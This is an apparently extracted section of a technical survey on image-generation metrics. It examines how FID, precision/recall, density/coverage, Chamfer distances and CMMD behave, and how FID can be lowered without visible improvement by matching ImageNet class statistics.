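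Whether poor fidelity or low diversity affects FID more may depend on the reference set. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that FID followed fidelity more closely on two collections of faces, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, and diversity more closely on the varied images of ImageNet, Flickr30K and COCO. But when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared versions of StyleGAN on FFHQ, those with more diversity received better FID scores. A version whose faces were nearly all defective scored about as well as one with good but less varied faces. The relative effect of fidelity and diversity therefore probably depends on the generators as well.

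### BigGAN and IMM

In a more recent example, Vashist and colleagues compared BigGAN with IMM, a newer model that can produce an image in a single step. BigGAN had the better FID (6.67 against 8.11), but they found IMM's images visibly more diverse in sample sheets for eight ImageNet categories. No panel of raters checked this impression, but IMM's higher recall, a separate measure of diversity, supports it (0.38 against 0.06 for BigGAN).

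Merging fidelity and diversity into one number is only part of the explanation. The FIDs come from Inception features, while the recall values come from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images. The Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features was 743 for BigGAN and 384 for IMM, so changing the feature network was enough to put IMM ahead. Neither Fréchet distance shows that the two models differ mainly in diversity.

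### Real photographs as the generated set

In the same paper, Vashist and colleagues also computed FID with real photographs in place of generated images. They drew random photographs from the ImageNet training set and compared them with the statistics of the whole set of about 1.2 million. The FID was 4.13 for 10,000 photographs, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000.

Multiplying each score by its number of photographs gives about 41,300, 41,100 and 42,500. The scores are therefore almost proportional to 1/N, as expected if they consisted entirely of finite-sample bias.

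A program that output 50,000 stored photographs would have beaten every generator in the paper's comparison except those trained to minimize a Fréchet distance. The best of the other generators scored 0.93, and it had the advantage of using 100,000 images. Vashist and colleagues filled a set of 50,000 images by repeating 20,000 distinct photographs. This set scored 1.82, slightly better than DiT-XL/2 at 1.92. Using held-out photographs as the reference would probably not change these results much, because a large random sample of training photographs has nearly the same mean and covariance as the held-out ones.

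Vashist and colleagues also conclude that a method can have a low FID and still cover the real data poorly. Their random subsets are weak evidence for this, because ten thousand random photographs include about ten from each of the 1,000 categories, which makes them a sparse but representative sample. When they removed half the categories and kept the set at 50,000 photographs, FID rose from 0.76 to 7.80. FID can therefore detect large gaps in coverage, but it cannot distinguish new images from copies. *M3-Score* (2026), a proposal for generated radiology images, accordingly scores memorization separately from fidelity and coverage.

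### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Sajjadi and colleagues introduced precision and recall for generators by splitting each distribution into a shared part and a remainder:

real = β × shared + (1 − β) × missed

generated = α × shared + (1 − α) × spurious

Here α is the precision and β is the recall. If the real data are half cats and half dogs, and a generator produces only perfect cat images, the shared part is the cats, so the precision is 1 and the recall is 0.5. If it produces both animals in the wrong proportions, there are several ways to choose the shared part, which give a curve of possible precision and recall pairs.

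Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced the curve with two numbers, computed from the balls described earlier. Each ball extends from a sample to its third-nearest neighbour in the same set (k = 3). A larger k makes the balls larger and raises both numbers.

The balls can cover far too much. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes a generator that outputs only two images, copies of the two training images that lie farthest apart. With k = 1, the ball around each copy extends to the other, so it contains the whole training set. Precision is 1, and recall is very likely to be 1 too. The pentagons also score 1.00 on both.

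The density and coverage metrics of Naeem and colleagues use only the balls around real samples, so stray generated samples cannot enlarge the balls. Density is the average number of balls that contain each generated sample, divided by k. Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated sample. When the real and generated distributions are identical, the expected density is 1 and the expected coverage is about 1 − 1/2ᵏ in large sets of equal size, or 0.97 at k = 5.

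Density can exceed 1, so well-placed samples can compensate for bad ones. In the pentagon example with k = 1, the centre point lies in all five real balls and each outer point lies in two, so the density is (5 + 5 × 2)/6 = 2.5. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, give a case in which two samples contribute 1.5 each and a bad one contributes 0. The average is 1, which looks ideal. They cap each contribution at 1, which lowers the average to 2/3.

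Coverage has a different weakness, since one generated sample can cover many real samples by lying in the balls around them. *CADMA* addresses this by pairing each real sample with at most one generated sample. Covered real samples left without a partner then indicate regions where the generator produces too few samples.

In the noise test by Vashist and colleagues, where precision and recall stayed at 1.00, density and coverage were only slightly more sensitive to the noise. The researchers compressed photographs from LAION, a large web collection, with Stable Diffusion's image encoder, added noise to the compressed versions, and then decoded them. With DINOv2 features and k = 3, coverage stayed at or above 0.99 at all six noise levels, and density fell only from 1.21 to 1.18. With Inception features on ImageNet photographs, precision fell slightly, to 0.96, and density fell from 1.13 to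 0.93.

This test was more likely than an ordinary evaluation to count damaged images as realistic, because the reference set contained the undamaged original of every noisy photograph. A noisy version counted as realistic as long as it stayed within the ball around its own original, and a generator's images have no such originals. The result shows that membership in a ball is weak evidence of image quality. It does not show that precision is always near 1, since precision was only 0.51 at k = 1 in the test with 10,000 real ImageNet photographs.

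Vashist and colleagues also used Inception features to compare 10,000 images from iMF-XL/2, a one-step generator, with 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Coverage was 0.50 at k = 1, 0.88 at k = 3 and 0.97 at k = 5. They cite the increase as evidence that such measures depend too much on k. But Naeem and colleagues' formula gives the same three values for a perfect generator, so coverage did not distinguish iMF-XL/2 from one in this setting.

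### Nearest-neighbour distances in both directions

Vashist and colleagues propose replacing the balls with nearest-neighbour distances, which give two scores. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from each generated image to its nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real image to its nearest generated one. Lower is better for both, and either can average over several nearest neighbours instead of one. The name comes from the Chamfer distance, a standard measure for comparing 3D point clouds, which adds the two directions together. Keeping them separate helps distinguish a lack of variety from bad samples. For the pentagons, Chamfer-Fidelity is about 0.72 and Chamfer-Coverage about 0.66, so both scores distinguish the two sets.

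In the noise test on LAION photographs, Chamfer-Fidelity rose at every step, from 31.38 to 34.96. It also separated generators with similar FIDs. StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 had FIDs of 2.09 and 1.92, but DiT-XL/2 did much better on both Chamfer scores. It got 58.00 for fidelity and 53.91 for coverage, while StyleGAN-XL got 76.17 and 62.56. BigGAN and one-step IMM had similar Chamfer-Fidelity, at 81.82 and 80.50, but their Chamfer-Coverage differed widely, at 70.67 and 59.99, which matches the sample sheets. The Chamfer scores for these four generators use DINOv2 features scaled to length 1, with the distances multiplied by 100.

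Copying is an even bigger problem for Chamfer-Fidelity than for FID, because an exact copy of a reference photograph has a distance of zero. On ImageNet with Inception features and three neighbours, even the noisiest versions of the reference photographs scored 10.57, better than the 11.21 for undamaged photographs drawn separately from the reference set. Generated images can also score better than real photographs. With one neighbour and 10,000 reference photographs, iMF-XL/2 scored 10.50 and real photographs 10.59. A generator that favours typical pictures may produce images that are closer to the reference photographs than other real photographs are, since real photographs include unusual ones.

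Chamfer-Coverage also changes little when the generator gets the proportions wrong, because each real image needs only one generated image nearby. Vashist and colleagues tested this with sets of 50,000 real ImageNet photographs, in which they changed how common the 1,000 categories were or left some out. Higher is better for recall, and lower is better for the other two measures.

| Set of real photographs | FID | Recall | Chamfer-Coverage |
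|---|---|---|---|
| All categories equally common | 0.76 | 0.71 | 10.09 |
| 100 categories make up 20% of the set instead of 10% | 1.32 | 0.71 | 10.10 |
| 100 categories make up 50% | 7.72 | 0.71 | 10.26 |
| 100 categories make up 90% | 26.64 | 0.74 | 11.14 |
| 500 categories missing | 7.80 | 0.56 | 11.23 |
| 900 categories missing | 35.46 | 0.36 | 12.99 |

Doubling the share of 100 categories raised FID by almost three quarters but barely changed Chamfer-Coverage. However, FID was nearly the same for a set in which 100 categories made up half the images and a set that lacked 500 categories, whereas Chamfer-Coverage clearly distinguished the two.

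Chamfer-Coverage also depends on the number of images. In the test with random training photographs, it fell from 10.57 at 10,000 photographs to 9.56 at 50,000. Vashist and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a denser set leaves fewer real images without a close neighbour. But as with FID, values are comparable only between sets of the same size.

Like FID, both Chamfer measures depend on a feature network. If the network gives a flawed image nearly the same features as a real one, the distance between them will be small. A difference in only a few of the thousands of features may also have little effect on the distance. *Position* reports that every fidelity and diversity metric it tested failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical, and attributes most of the failures to straight-line distance. It did not test the Chamfer measures,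 but they use the same distance.

Vashist and colleagues repeated the test with random training photographs on Inception and four sizes of DINOv2. Chamfer-Coverage improved with more photographs on all five networks, by between 9% and 14%. This doesn't show that the measure ranks generators in the same order on each network. Even scaling one network's features differently can change a close ranking. Without scaling the DINOv2 features to length 1, BigGAN came out slightly ahead of one-step IMM on fidelity, at 43.30 against 43.40, while IMM kept its clear lead on coverage.

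## Text-to-image models: distortions that lower FID

A feature network works best on images like those it was trained on, and text-to-image models often produce images unlike Inception-v3's training data. That data consisted of about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, usually showing one prominent object. Users of text-to-image models can request a crowded street market, a watercolour of a robot or a page from a comic. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana et al., 2024) argues that Inception's features represent such varied content poorly, and urges researchers to reconsider FID as their main measure of image quality. It proposes replacing FID with CMMD, which uses a different feature network and a different distance.

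The tests used two text-to-image models, Muse (2023) and Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022), which are now several generations old. The usual benchmark at the time was COCO 30K, a set of 30,000 captioned photographs. A model generates images from the captions, and the photographs are the reference set.

### Are Inception's features Gaussian?

Inception-v3 classifies images into 1,000 categories by applying a linear rule to the same 2,048 features that FID uses. Because it does this accurately, Jayasumana and colleagues expected the features to form at least 1,000 clusters, which a single Gaussian cannot reproduce. A two-dimensional map of the COCO 30K features showed several clusters, although such maps can show clusters in data that have none.

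Three standard statistical tests gave firmer evidence. Mardia's two tests check whether a sample's skewness and kurtosis (roughly, the heaviness of its tails) match those of a Gaussian, and the Henze-Zirkler test measures the sample's overall distance from a Gaussian. All three rejected the hypothesis that the data are Gaussian, with p-values of zero to machine precision.

With 30,000 images, even a trivial departure from a Gaussian could give a tiny p-value. The kurtosis test also shows how large the departure is. Its statistic is

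√(n / (8d(d + 2))) × (average of r⁴ − d(d + 2))

for n images and d features, where r is an image's distance from the mean after rescaling the cloud to have equal spread in every direction. The *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024) puts the statistic at 19,023, when a Gaussian would give a value within a few units of zero. With n = 30,000 and d = 2,048, the average of r⁴ must then be about 4.83 million, against 4.20 million for a Gaussian. Since r² always averages 2,048, its standard deviation works out at about 800, more than twelve times the 64 expected of a Gaussian. The departure is therefore large as well as certain.

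CLIP's features failed the same tests, so a better feature network would not fix the Gaussian fit. But a poor fit does not necessarily produce wrong rankings. The Fréchet distance can miss large differences between distributions constructed to have equal means and covariances, but real generators usually differ in their means and covariances too. The other experiments test whether FID gives misleading results for actual images.

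### Damage that improves the score

Jayasumana and colleagues distorted images by altering a compressed version of each one, whereas Heusel and colleagues had applied blur and noise directly to the pixels in 2017. They used VQGAN, a network that turns an image into a grid of codes from a fixed vocabulary and can rebuild the image from them. With probability p, they replaced each code with a random one, then rebuilt the image. The rebuilt images contain misplaced patches of plausible texture and deformed objects, and they look worse as p rises.

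For images generated by Muse, replacing each code with 20% probability lowered FID from 21.40 to 18.02, so the damaged images scored better than the originals, while CMMD rose from 0.721 to 1.190. Images from Stable Diffusion showed the same pattern.

Jayasumana and colleagues also damaged the COCO photographs and compared them with the clean originals. FID again fell over the first few levels of damage. An untouched copy would have scored zero, so the fall must have started from images that VQGAN had already altered.

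They suggest that FID detects blur and noise because Inception's training photographs contained no extreme versions of either, but they do not explain why other damage should lower the score. Random codes may lower it by making the images more varied. Lee and Kim found that the features of Stable Diffusion 1.5 varied much less than the real ones in at least one important direction. In the one-dimensional formula, adding spread to a generator that has too little reduces its distance from the real data, even if the added variation consists of defects. Checking this explanation would require the means and covariances before and after the damage, which the paper does not report.

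### Unfinished images

Muse and Stable Diffusion build an image over many steps, so stopping earlier gives worse images. Muse first fills in a coarse grid of codes over 24 steps and then adds detail over 8 more. Jayasumana and colleagues scored its output at successive refinement steps. CMMD improved at every step, but FID worsened, and every early-stopped version had a better FID than the finished one. Extrapolating FID to infinitely many images, as Chong and Forsyth recommend, did not change the pattern.

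The Stable Diffusion experiment ran for 100 steps, with a close look at the last few. Both scores improved during the early steps, when the images were still full of noise. CMMD kept improving to the end, but FID got worse over the final two steps. The late changes are subtle, and no raters checked whether people could see them, so this is weaker evidence than the Muse result.

Raters compared the finished Muse model with a version stopped after 20 of the 24 coarse steps and 3 of the 8 detail steps. Both versions generated images for the 1,633 prompts in PartiPrompts, which range from animals to abstract ideas. For each prompt, three raters saw one image from each version and chose the one that looked better, or neither. A version won the prompt if at least two raters chose its image.

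| Measure | Finished Muse | Muse stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| FID extrapolated to infinitely many images | 20.16 | 17.19 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Lower is better for the four automatic scores, and only CMMD matched the raters' judgments. KID applies a different distance to the same Inception features as FID, yet both gave better scores to the unfinished images, so the features are the most likely cause of the mismatch.

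Both versions started from the same random numbers, so paired images had nearly the same content and differed mainly in quality. The early-stopped version is therefore unlikely to have scored better on FID because its subjects were more varied. However, the raters judged images generated from PartiPrompts, while the automatic scores came from images generated from COCO captions. The experiment shows that FID can misrank two models even when the difference in quality is large and obvious. Because it compared only one pair of models, it cannot show how often this happens or how well CMMD would rank a dozen unrelated generators.

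### How CMMD works

CMMD is the squared MMD between the CLIP features of real and generated images, multiplied by 1,000 to make the numbers readable:

CMMD = 1000 × (average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y))

Here x and x′ are the feature vectors of two different real images, and y and y′ those of two different generated images. The similarity k, called the kernel, is Gaussian:

k(x, y) = exp(−||x − y||² / (2σ²))

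Two identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ, which Jayasumana and colleagues fixed at 10, determines how quickly the similarity falls. Despite its name, a Gaussian kernel doesn't assume that the features follow a Gaussian distribution.

Switching to CLIP addresses the narrowness of Inception's training, since CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, many of them complex scenes. Switching to MMD removes the Gaussian fit and the finite-sample bias. KID had already removed both, but its cubic kernel misses differences that appear only in moments above the third order. A Gaussian kernel captures these too, since the true MMD is then zero only if the two distributions are identical.

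Neither change separates fidelity from diversity, so CMMD shares that fault with FID, as *CADMA* points out.

Jayasumana and colleagues scored Stable Diffusion on random subsets of COCO 30K and found that FID needed more than 20,000 images to give a reliable value, while CMMD was consistent even for small sets. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) computes every CMMD from 2,000 images.

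MMD is also faster to calculate. On one of Google's AI chips, computing the distance between two sets of 30,000 feature vectors took 0.07 seconds with MMD and 7 seconds with the Fréchet formula. Extracting features took about as long with CLIP as with Inception, so the main saving comes from generating fewer images.

### The width of the kernel

CMMD's width of 10 is so large that the score depends almost entirely on the means. CLIP's vectors are scaled to length 1, so no two are more than 2 apart, and ||x − y||² is at most 4. Every similarity therefore lies between exp(−4/200), about 0.98, and 1. Over so narrow a range the exponential is almost a straight line, and expanding it gives

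CMMD ≈ 9.9 × ||μr − μg||² + 0.05 × ||Mr − Mg||²

where μr and μg are the mean CLIP vectors of the real and generated images. Mr and Mg are tables holding the average product of each pair of features, and the last term adds up the squared differences between their entries. For vectors of length 1 that sum cannot exceed 2. Two sets with the same mean CLIP vector thus have a CMMD of at most about 0.1, however different they are otherwise. The two versions of Muse scored 0.721 and 0.951.

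Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026) prove the general version of this result in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*. As the kernel widens, the squared MMD approaches ||μr − μg||²/σ², and differences in covariance contribute only much smaller terms. CMMD can distinguish any two distributions in principle, but in practice it is close to ten times the squared distance between the two means, so it uses less information about the shape of the clouds than FID does.

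This would explain why Jayasumana and colleagues found that the kernel's width hardly affected the trends, since widening an already wide kernel only rescales the score. It would also explain why CMMD needs so few images, because almost all of FID's bias in the simplified calculation came from the covariance, which CMMD makes little use of.

CMMD can still detect some loss of variety, because when vectors of length 1 point in similar directions, their mean is longer. But it barely changes when the mean stays the same, as can happen when a generator varies the lighting too little and the background too much.

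Radzikowski and Modrzejewski measured this kind of insensitivity on Inception features. They took two samples of 780 real images, changed the features of one sample slightly, and tested whether MMD could tell the samples apart. They used a Gaussian kernel with its width set to the median pairwise distance. MMD detected a small shift of the mean in all 20 trials but a rotation of the features in only 3, although the rotation was at least as large a change by the Wasserstein distance. With 10,000 images per sample, it detected the rotation every time. They did not test CMMD, whose kernel is at least five times as wide relative to the median distance and should be even less sensitive.

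A kernel can also be too narrow, in which case it treats almost all images as equally dissimilar. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) illustrates the problems with both narrow and wide kernels, using a test of whether two samples in a plane differ by more than a set tolerance. The test detected the difference 79% of the time when the kernel width was a tenth of the median distance, 90% at three tenths, 33% at the median and 4% at twice the median.

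### Does CMMD agree with people?

Later studies disagree about whether CMMD matches human judgement better than FID. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared several metrics with human preferences on HPDv3, a large collection of ratings, for nine generators and a set of real images. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.648 for FID and 0.527 for CMMD, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Both metrics placed Kolors, the generator that people liked best, near the bottom. CMMD put Stable Diffusion 3 marginally ahead of the real images, although people ranked that generator seventh of the ten.

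Jia and colleagues report correlations of 0.771 for FID and 0.657 for CMMD on AGIQA, a benchmark with six older generators. But the correlations computed from the scores they print for those generators are about 0.26 for FID and 0.49 for CMMD, which would put CMMD ahead. Six generators are too few to settle which metric correlates better.

In *TRIG*, which proposes a metric for realistic texture, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that CMMD matched human judgements better than FID did. They showed 24 people pairs of images, mostly from generators trained on ImageNet, and collected 4,800 choices of the image with the more realistic texture. A good metric should correlate negatively with these choices, because more realistic images should be closer to real ones. The correlation was −0.750 for their own metric, −0.683 for CMMD and +0.467, which has the wrong sign, for FID.

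CMMD did badly on RAISE, a set of 480 generated images that people rated for realness on a scale from 0 to 100. In *Gram-MMD*, Napolitano and Nguyen (2026) sorted these images by rating into 24 groups of 20 and measured each group's distance from 1,000 COCO photographs. CMMD distinguished the groups reasonably well up to ratings of about 60, but not above that. Xu, Cui and colleagues used the same groups and found almost no correlation between CMMD and the ratings (+0.044). The weakness at high ratings matters most for current generators, whose images are often close to photographs.

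FID had a correlation of +0.269 on RAISE, but this is weak evidence about FID in normal use, because a covariance computed from 20 images can describe variation in at most 19 of the 2,048 directions in feature space.

Napolitano and Nguyen attribute CMMD's failure to CLIP's training, which rewards features that match an image to its caption. Captions rarely mention skin texture or sensor noise, so once an image shows its subject convincingly, this training does little to make CLIP's features reflect what still looks artificial. In another test, they used street photographs as the reference set. By CMMD, computer-rendered street scenes were closer to this set (0.494) than real photographs of cars in other settings were (0.517).

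The rendered scenes, unlike the car photographs, imitate the content of the reference photographs. So although the paper calls this result an inversion, CMMD may have measured the difference in content correctly. It would be a mistake to read the result as a ranking of realism, and the same applies to FID whenever the reference set and the generated images have different subjects.

*M3-Score* notes that CLIP learned from natural images, so CMMD, which relies on CLIP, may also be unreliable for radiology scans. The diversity paper that uses 2,000 images calls CMMD the modern standard for perceptual quality but treats it as only a partial reference, because the paper's method deliberately makes images more varied, which worsens the CMMD score.

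### Features or distance

Changing the features and the distance together, as CMMD does, makes it hard to tell which change helped. Jayasumana and colleagues' comparison with raters did not include the Fréchet distance on CLIP features, which would have shown whether new features were enough. Jia and colleagues did include it on HPDv3, so their correlations with human ratings cover all four combinations:

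| Feature network | Fréchet distance | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.648 (FID) | 0.515 (KID) |
| CLIP | 0.491 | 0.527 (CMMD) |

On this benchmark, neither change improved on FID. With only ten image sources, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, but the table does not support the idea that CLIP or MMD is better in general.

Xu, Cui and colleagues separated the two factors more directly. Their feature network comes from a GAN trained on close-up photographs of textures, and they normally compare its features with a variant of the Wasserstein distance that needs no Gaussian fit. Replacing that distance with MMD made little difference, giving correlations of −0.770 on RAISE and −0.767 in their own study. With the Fréchet distance, the correlations were weaker, at −0.590 and −0.600. When they kept the original distance but trained the GAN on ImageNet instead of textures,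 the correlations became +0.349 and +0.283, so the metric tended to give better scores to the images that people found less realistic.

The metric thus agreed with human judgments only when it used suitable features, and the choice of distance affected how closely it agreed. On RAISE, the Fréchet distance may again have done worse partly because each group had only 20 images, too few to estimate a covariance even for this network's 128 features.

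## Lowering FID by matching ImageNet classes

None of the 1,000 ImageNet categories that Inception-v3 learned is a face or a person. To study how this affects FID, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2022) cut a face generator's FID by two thirds just by choosing which of its pictures to score. The chosen pictures looked no better than the rest.

### One step before the class scores

Inception-v3 computes its 1,000 class scores s from the 2,048 features f that FID uses:

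s = Wf + b

W is a fixed table of weights, and b is a fixed list of offsets. A map of this form is called affine. A final rescaling turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

If a set of images has feature mean μ and covariance Σ, its class scores have mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped. A generator that matches the real features in mean and covariance therefore also matches the average score of every class and the way the scores vary together. The reverse need not hold, because 1,000 scores cannot determine 2,048 features. Still, when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance on features and on class scores for many training snapshots of StyleGAN2, the two distances were almost perfectly correlated. They warn that other architectures might behave differently.

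A classifier's features can also omit anything that doesn't help tell the categories apart. For example, a network can classify ImageNet images without detecting that a person's eyes point in different directions. ImageNet classifiers also rely more on texture than on shape, so a face with believable skin but wrong proportions may have features fairly typical of real faces.

### Heatmaps for a single image

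To find which parts of an image affect FID most, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that influence a classifier's decision. Their method has four steps.

1. Compute the mean and covariance of 50,000 real images and of 49,999 generated ones, and hold them fixed.
2. Pass one more generated image through Inception-v3, update the generated mean and covariance to include it, and compute the FID.
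3. Calculate how much the FID would change if each activation in the image's 2,048 feature maps changed slightly. Square these values and average them over the 64 positions of each map, which gives one weight per map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps up and enlarge the resulting 8-by-8 grid to the size of the image.

Each feature is the unweighted average of its map, so a small change to an activation affects FID equally wherever in the map it occurs, and the weights contain no information about position. The heatmap shows where in the picture the most influential features are active. Because of the squaring, a bright area may raise or lower FID.

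On faces generated by StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, the bright areas of the heatmaps lay mostly outside the face, as they did in the average heatmap over 50,000 generated faces. They coincided with the object to which Inception-v3 assigned the highest probability, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard. Inception-v3 has no category for faces, so it classifies the image by something else in it, usually an accessory. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call such poorly fitting categories fringe classes, and the corresponding features fringe features.

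The result was different for cats, which have several ImageNet categories. The heatmaps for generated cats covered the animal much better, although they also highlighted background objects such as washbasins.

As a check, they divided the pixels of each face image into a more important and a less important half according to its heatmap, and added noise to one half at a time. Noise in the more important half raised FID more, which confirms that the heatmaps rank the regions correctly. FID still responds to changes in the face, though less than a viewer would expect. In the 2017 tests, twisting the middle of each portrait into a spiral raised the score at every step.

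### Matching the most likely class

If FID depends so heavily on accessories, a generator might improve its score by showing seat belts and bow ties as often as real photographs do. Suppose that 30% of real portraits and 20% of generated ones contain a seat belt, and that a single feature is 1 for portraits with a belt and 0 for the rest. The means differ by 0.1 and the standard deviations are 0.458 and 0.4, so the one-dimensional formula gives about 0.013. If generated portraits with belts are then sampled 1.5 times as often as before and the others 0.875 times as often, the share with belts rises to 30% and the distance drops to zero, even though the faces themselves have not changed.

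Kynkäänniemi and colleagues first tried this using only each image's most likely class. They counted how many of 50,000 real images Inception-v3 assigned to each class. Then they generated images, keeping each one only if its class still had fewer generated images than real ones, until the counts were equal. For faces, the FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, or 11%. It fell by 8% to 11% for cats, cars, places and dogs.

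A real improvement should also lower the Fréchet distance in other networks' feature spaces. With ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, the distance for faces fell by 8.5%. With SwAV and CLIP, which were not trained to predict the ImageNet categories, it fell by only 0.7%.

### Choosing 50,000 images out of 250,000

A 10% drop in FID is too small for anyone to be sure of seeing a difference, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues looked for a much larger drop by matching all the features at once.

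1. Generate 250,000 candidate images with an unchanged StyleGAN2 and compute their Inception features.
2. Give every candidate a weight, with all weights equal at first.
3. Compute the weighted mean and covariance of the candidates, and from these the FID against 50,000 real images.
4. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the FID. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the score stops falling, which takes about 100,000 rounds and two days on one graphics card.
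5. Draw 50,000 images from the candidates, using the weights as probabilities, and compute an ordinary FID.

The last step can draw the same image more than once. Even with equal weights, only about 45,000 of the 50,000 drawn images would be distinct, and unequal weights reduce that number further.

The FID for faces fell from 5.30 to 1.78, while the Fréchet distance on CLIP features fell only from 2.76 to 2.64. The table shows the change in Fréchet distance for each feature network on all five collections. The dog experiment used 25,000 candidates and 4,678 real images.

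| Images | FID, random draw | FID, weighted draw | Change in FID | Change with ResNet-50 | Change with SwAV | Change with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −37% | −13% | −4% |
| Cats (LSUN) | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −42% | −9% | −11% |
| Cars (LSUN) | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −33% | −10% | −5% |
| Places (LSUN) | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −39% | −17% | −11% |
| Dogs (AFHQ-v2) | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −17% | −6% | −5% |

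Kynkäänniemi and colleagues write that a real improvement of 60% would be a major breakthrough and should be obvious to anyone looking at the pictures, but their sample sheets show no clear change. They also compared the 10% of candidates with the largest weights to the 10% with the smallest. Both groups had roughly the same proportions of realistic and visibly defective faces, so the optimization had not simply thrown out the bad pictures.

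KID fell even further than FID, by 87% to 96%, although nobody had optimized the weights for it. A version of KID with a Gaussian kernel fell by almost the same amount. FID's Gaussian assumption therefore can't be the main reason the trick works. This fits the Muse experiment, in which KID and FID both gave better scores to the unfinished images.

In a further experiment, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues traced the effect to the classes. They reduced each image to a list of its N most likely classes, without probabilities, and optimized the weights to match only these lists. FID fell steeply as N grew from 1 and levelled off slightly above 1.78. Lists of N classes from the middle of each image's ranking lowered FID far less. The method also matched covariances, so it reproduced how often classes occur together, such as a suit with a bow tie. Matching only the single most likely class cannot do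 this.

### The perceptual null space

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues say that an operation exploits the perceptual null space of FID if it changes the score without perceptibly changing the generated results. The term comes from linear algebra, where the null space of a matrix contains the inputs that it maps to zero. The perceptual null space similarly contains the changes that a viewer does not notice. The reverse problem occurs when sets that look nothing alike get the same score because their means and covariances match.

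For faces, resampling lowered FID by 3.5 points, at a time when competing methods on FFHQ typically differed by a point or less. The null space was thus large enough to hide or reverse most published differences. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues point out that altering the images or the generator to attack Inception-v3 directly would be much more powerful than resampling.

How much of the 66% can be attributed to the null space depends on how far one trusts the CLIP distance as a check. The CLIP distance might respond less to any improvement, so a 4% drop could reflect a large one. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues reply that it can fall by about 40% when the pictures visibly improve, as in the comparison of two GANs described below. Jia and colleagues raise the more serious objection that CLIP features, like Inception's, summarize the whole image and are insensitive to many changes in its appearance.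 A steady CLIP distance therefore can't prove that local defects stayed the same. The sample sheets independently support the conclusion that they did, though no panel of raters examined them. For cats and places, where the CLIP distance fell by 11%, part of the gain may have been real.

The same method lowers Fréchet distances for video. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of FID whose features come from a network trained to recognize human actions. Such a network can often identify the action from a single frame. For example, a visible saxophone is enough to identify "playing saxophone". Ge and colleagues generated eight times as many clips as they needed and selected 2,048 by optimized weights. This sharply lowered the distance, even though none of the clips contained any motion.

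### A GAN that gained from ImageNet by accident

Few people would spend two days choosing images to cheat on a benchmark, but a generator could learn to match ImageNet classes without anyone intending it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues were more worried about this accidental matching, and they found a likely case in Projected GAN.

A GAN's generator learns from the feedback of a second network, the discriminator, which is normally trained from scratch. Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021), in *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, instead passed all images through a fixed network already trained on ImageNet. They took features from four of its layers, mixed them with fixed random weights, and trained a small discriminator on the features at each of the four scales. This made training much faster. On church photographs, their GAN beat StyleGAN2's best FID after training on 1.1 million images, compared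 with 88 million for StyleGAN2, and took less than three hours instead of five days.

The discriminator used an EfficientNet instead of Inception to avoid training and scoring with the same features, but both networks had learned to separate the same ImageNet categories. In the resampling experiment, weights optimized only for Inception also lowered the ResNet-50 distance for faces by 37%, which indicates how much two such classifiers share. A discriminator with ImageNet features can detect when seat belts are too rare in generated images, and the generator then learns to correct this.

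Sauer and colleagues also ran a human preference study. They showed 28 people pairs of sheets, each with nine random images, and asked which sheet was better in fidelity and which in diversity. The images came from Projected GAN, StyleGAN2-ADA (a StyleGAN2 variant for small datasets), FastGAN and the real photographs. On faces, Projected GAN had a better FID than StyleGAN2-ADA (about 3 versus 7.32), but people preferred StyleGAN2-ADA. It got 32% of all fidelity wins and 24% of all diversity wins, compared with 5% and 12% for Projected GAN. Sauer and colleagues reported this problem and showed examples of badly proportioned faces.

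FID favoured Projected GAN over StyleGAN2-ADA on all ten datasets. People agreed overall, giving Projected GAN 25% of the fidelity wins and StyleGAN2-ADA 15%. They disagreed with FID most on faces, where they preferred StyleGAN2-ADA. They also preferred it on churches, street scenes and landscapes, but by smaller margins that may be due to chance.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then trained both kinds of GAN on FFHQ and compared them at nearly equal FID. They call their Projected GAN "Projected FastGAN" because it uses FastGAN's generator.

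| Measure | Projected FastGAN | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 5.28 | 5.30 |
| Recall | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Fréchet distance on CLIP features | 4.67 | 2.76 |

Projected FastGAN and StyleGAN2 have equal FID and recall. However, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw many more distorted faces in random samples from Projected FastGAN, and StyleGAN2 had a clearly lower CLIP distance. They concluded that Projected FastGAN's FID was too low for the quality of its images, and that information had leaked from the pretrained network.

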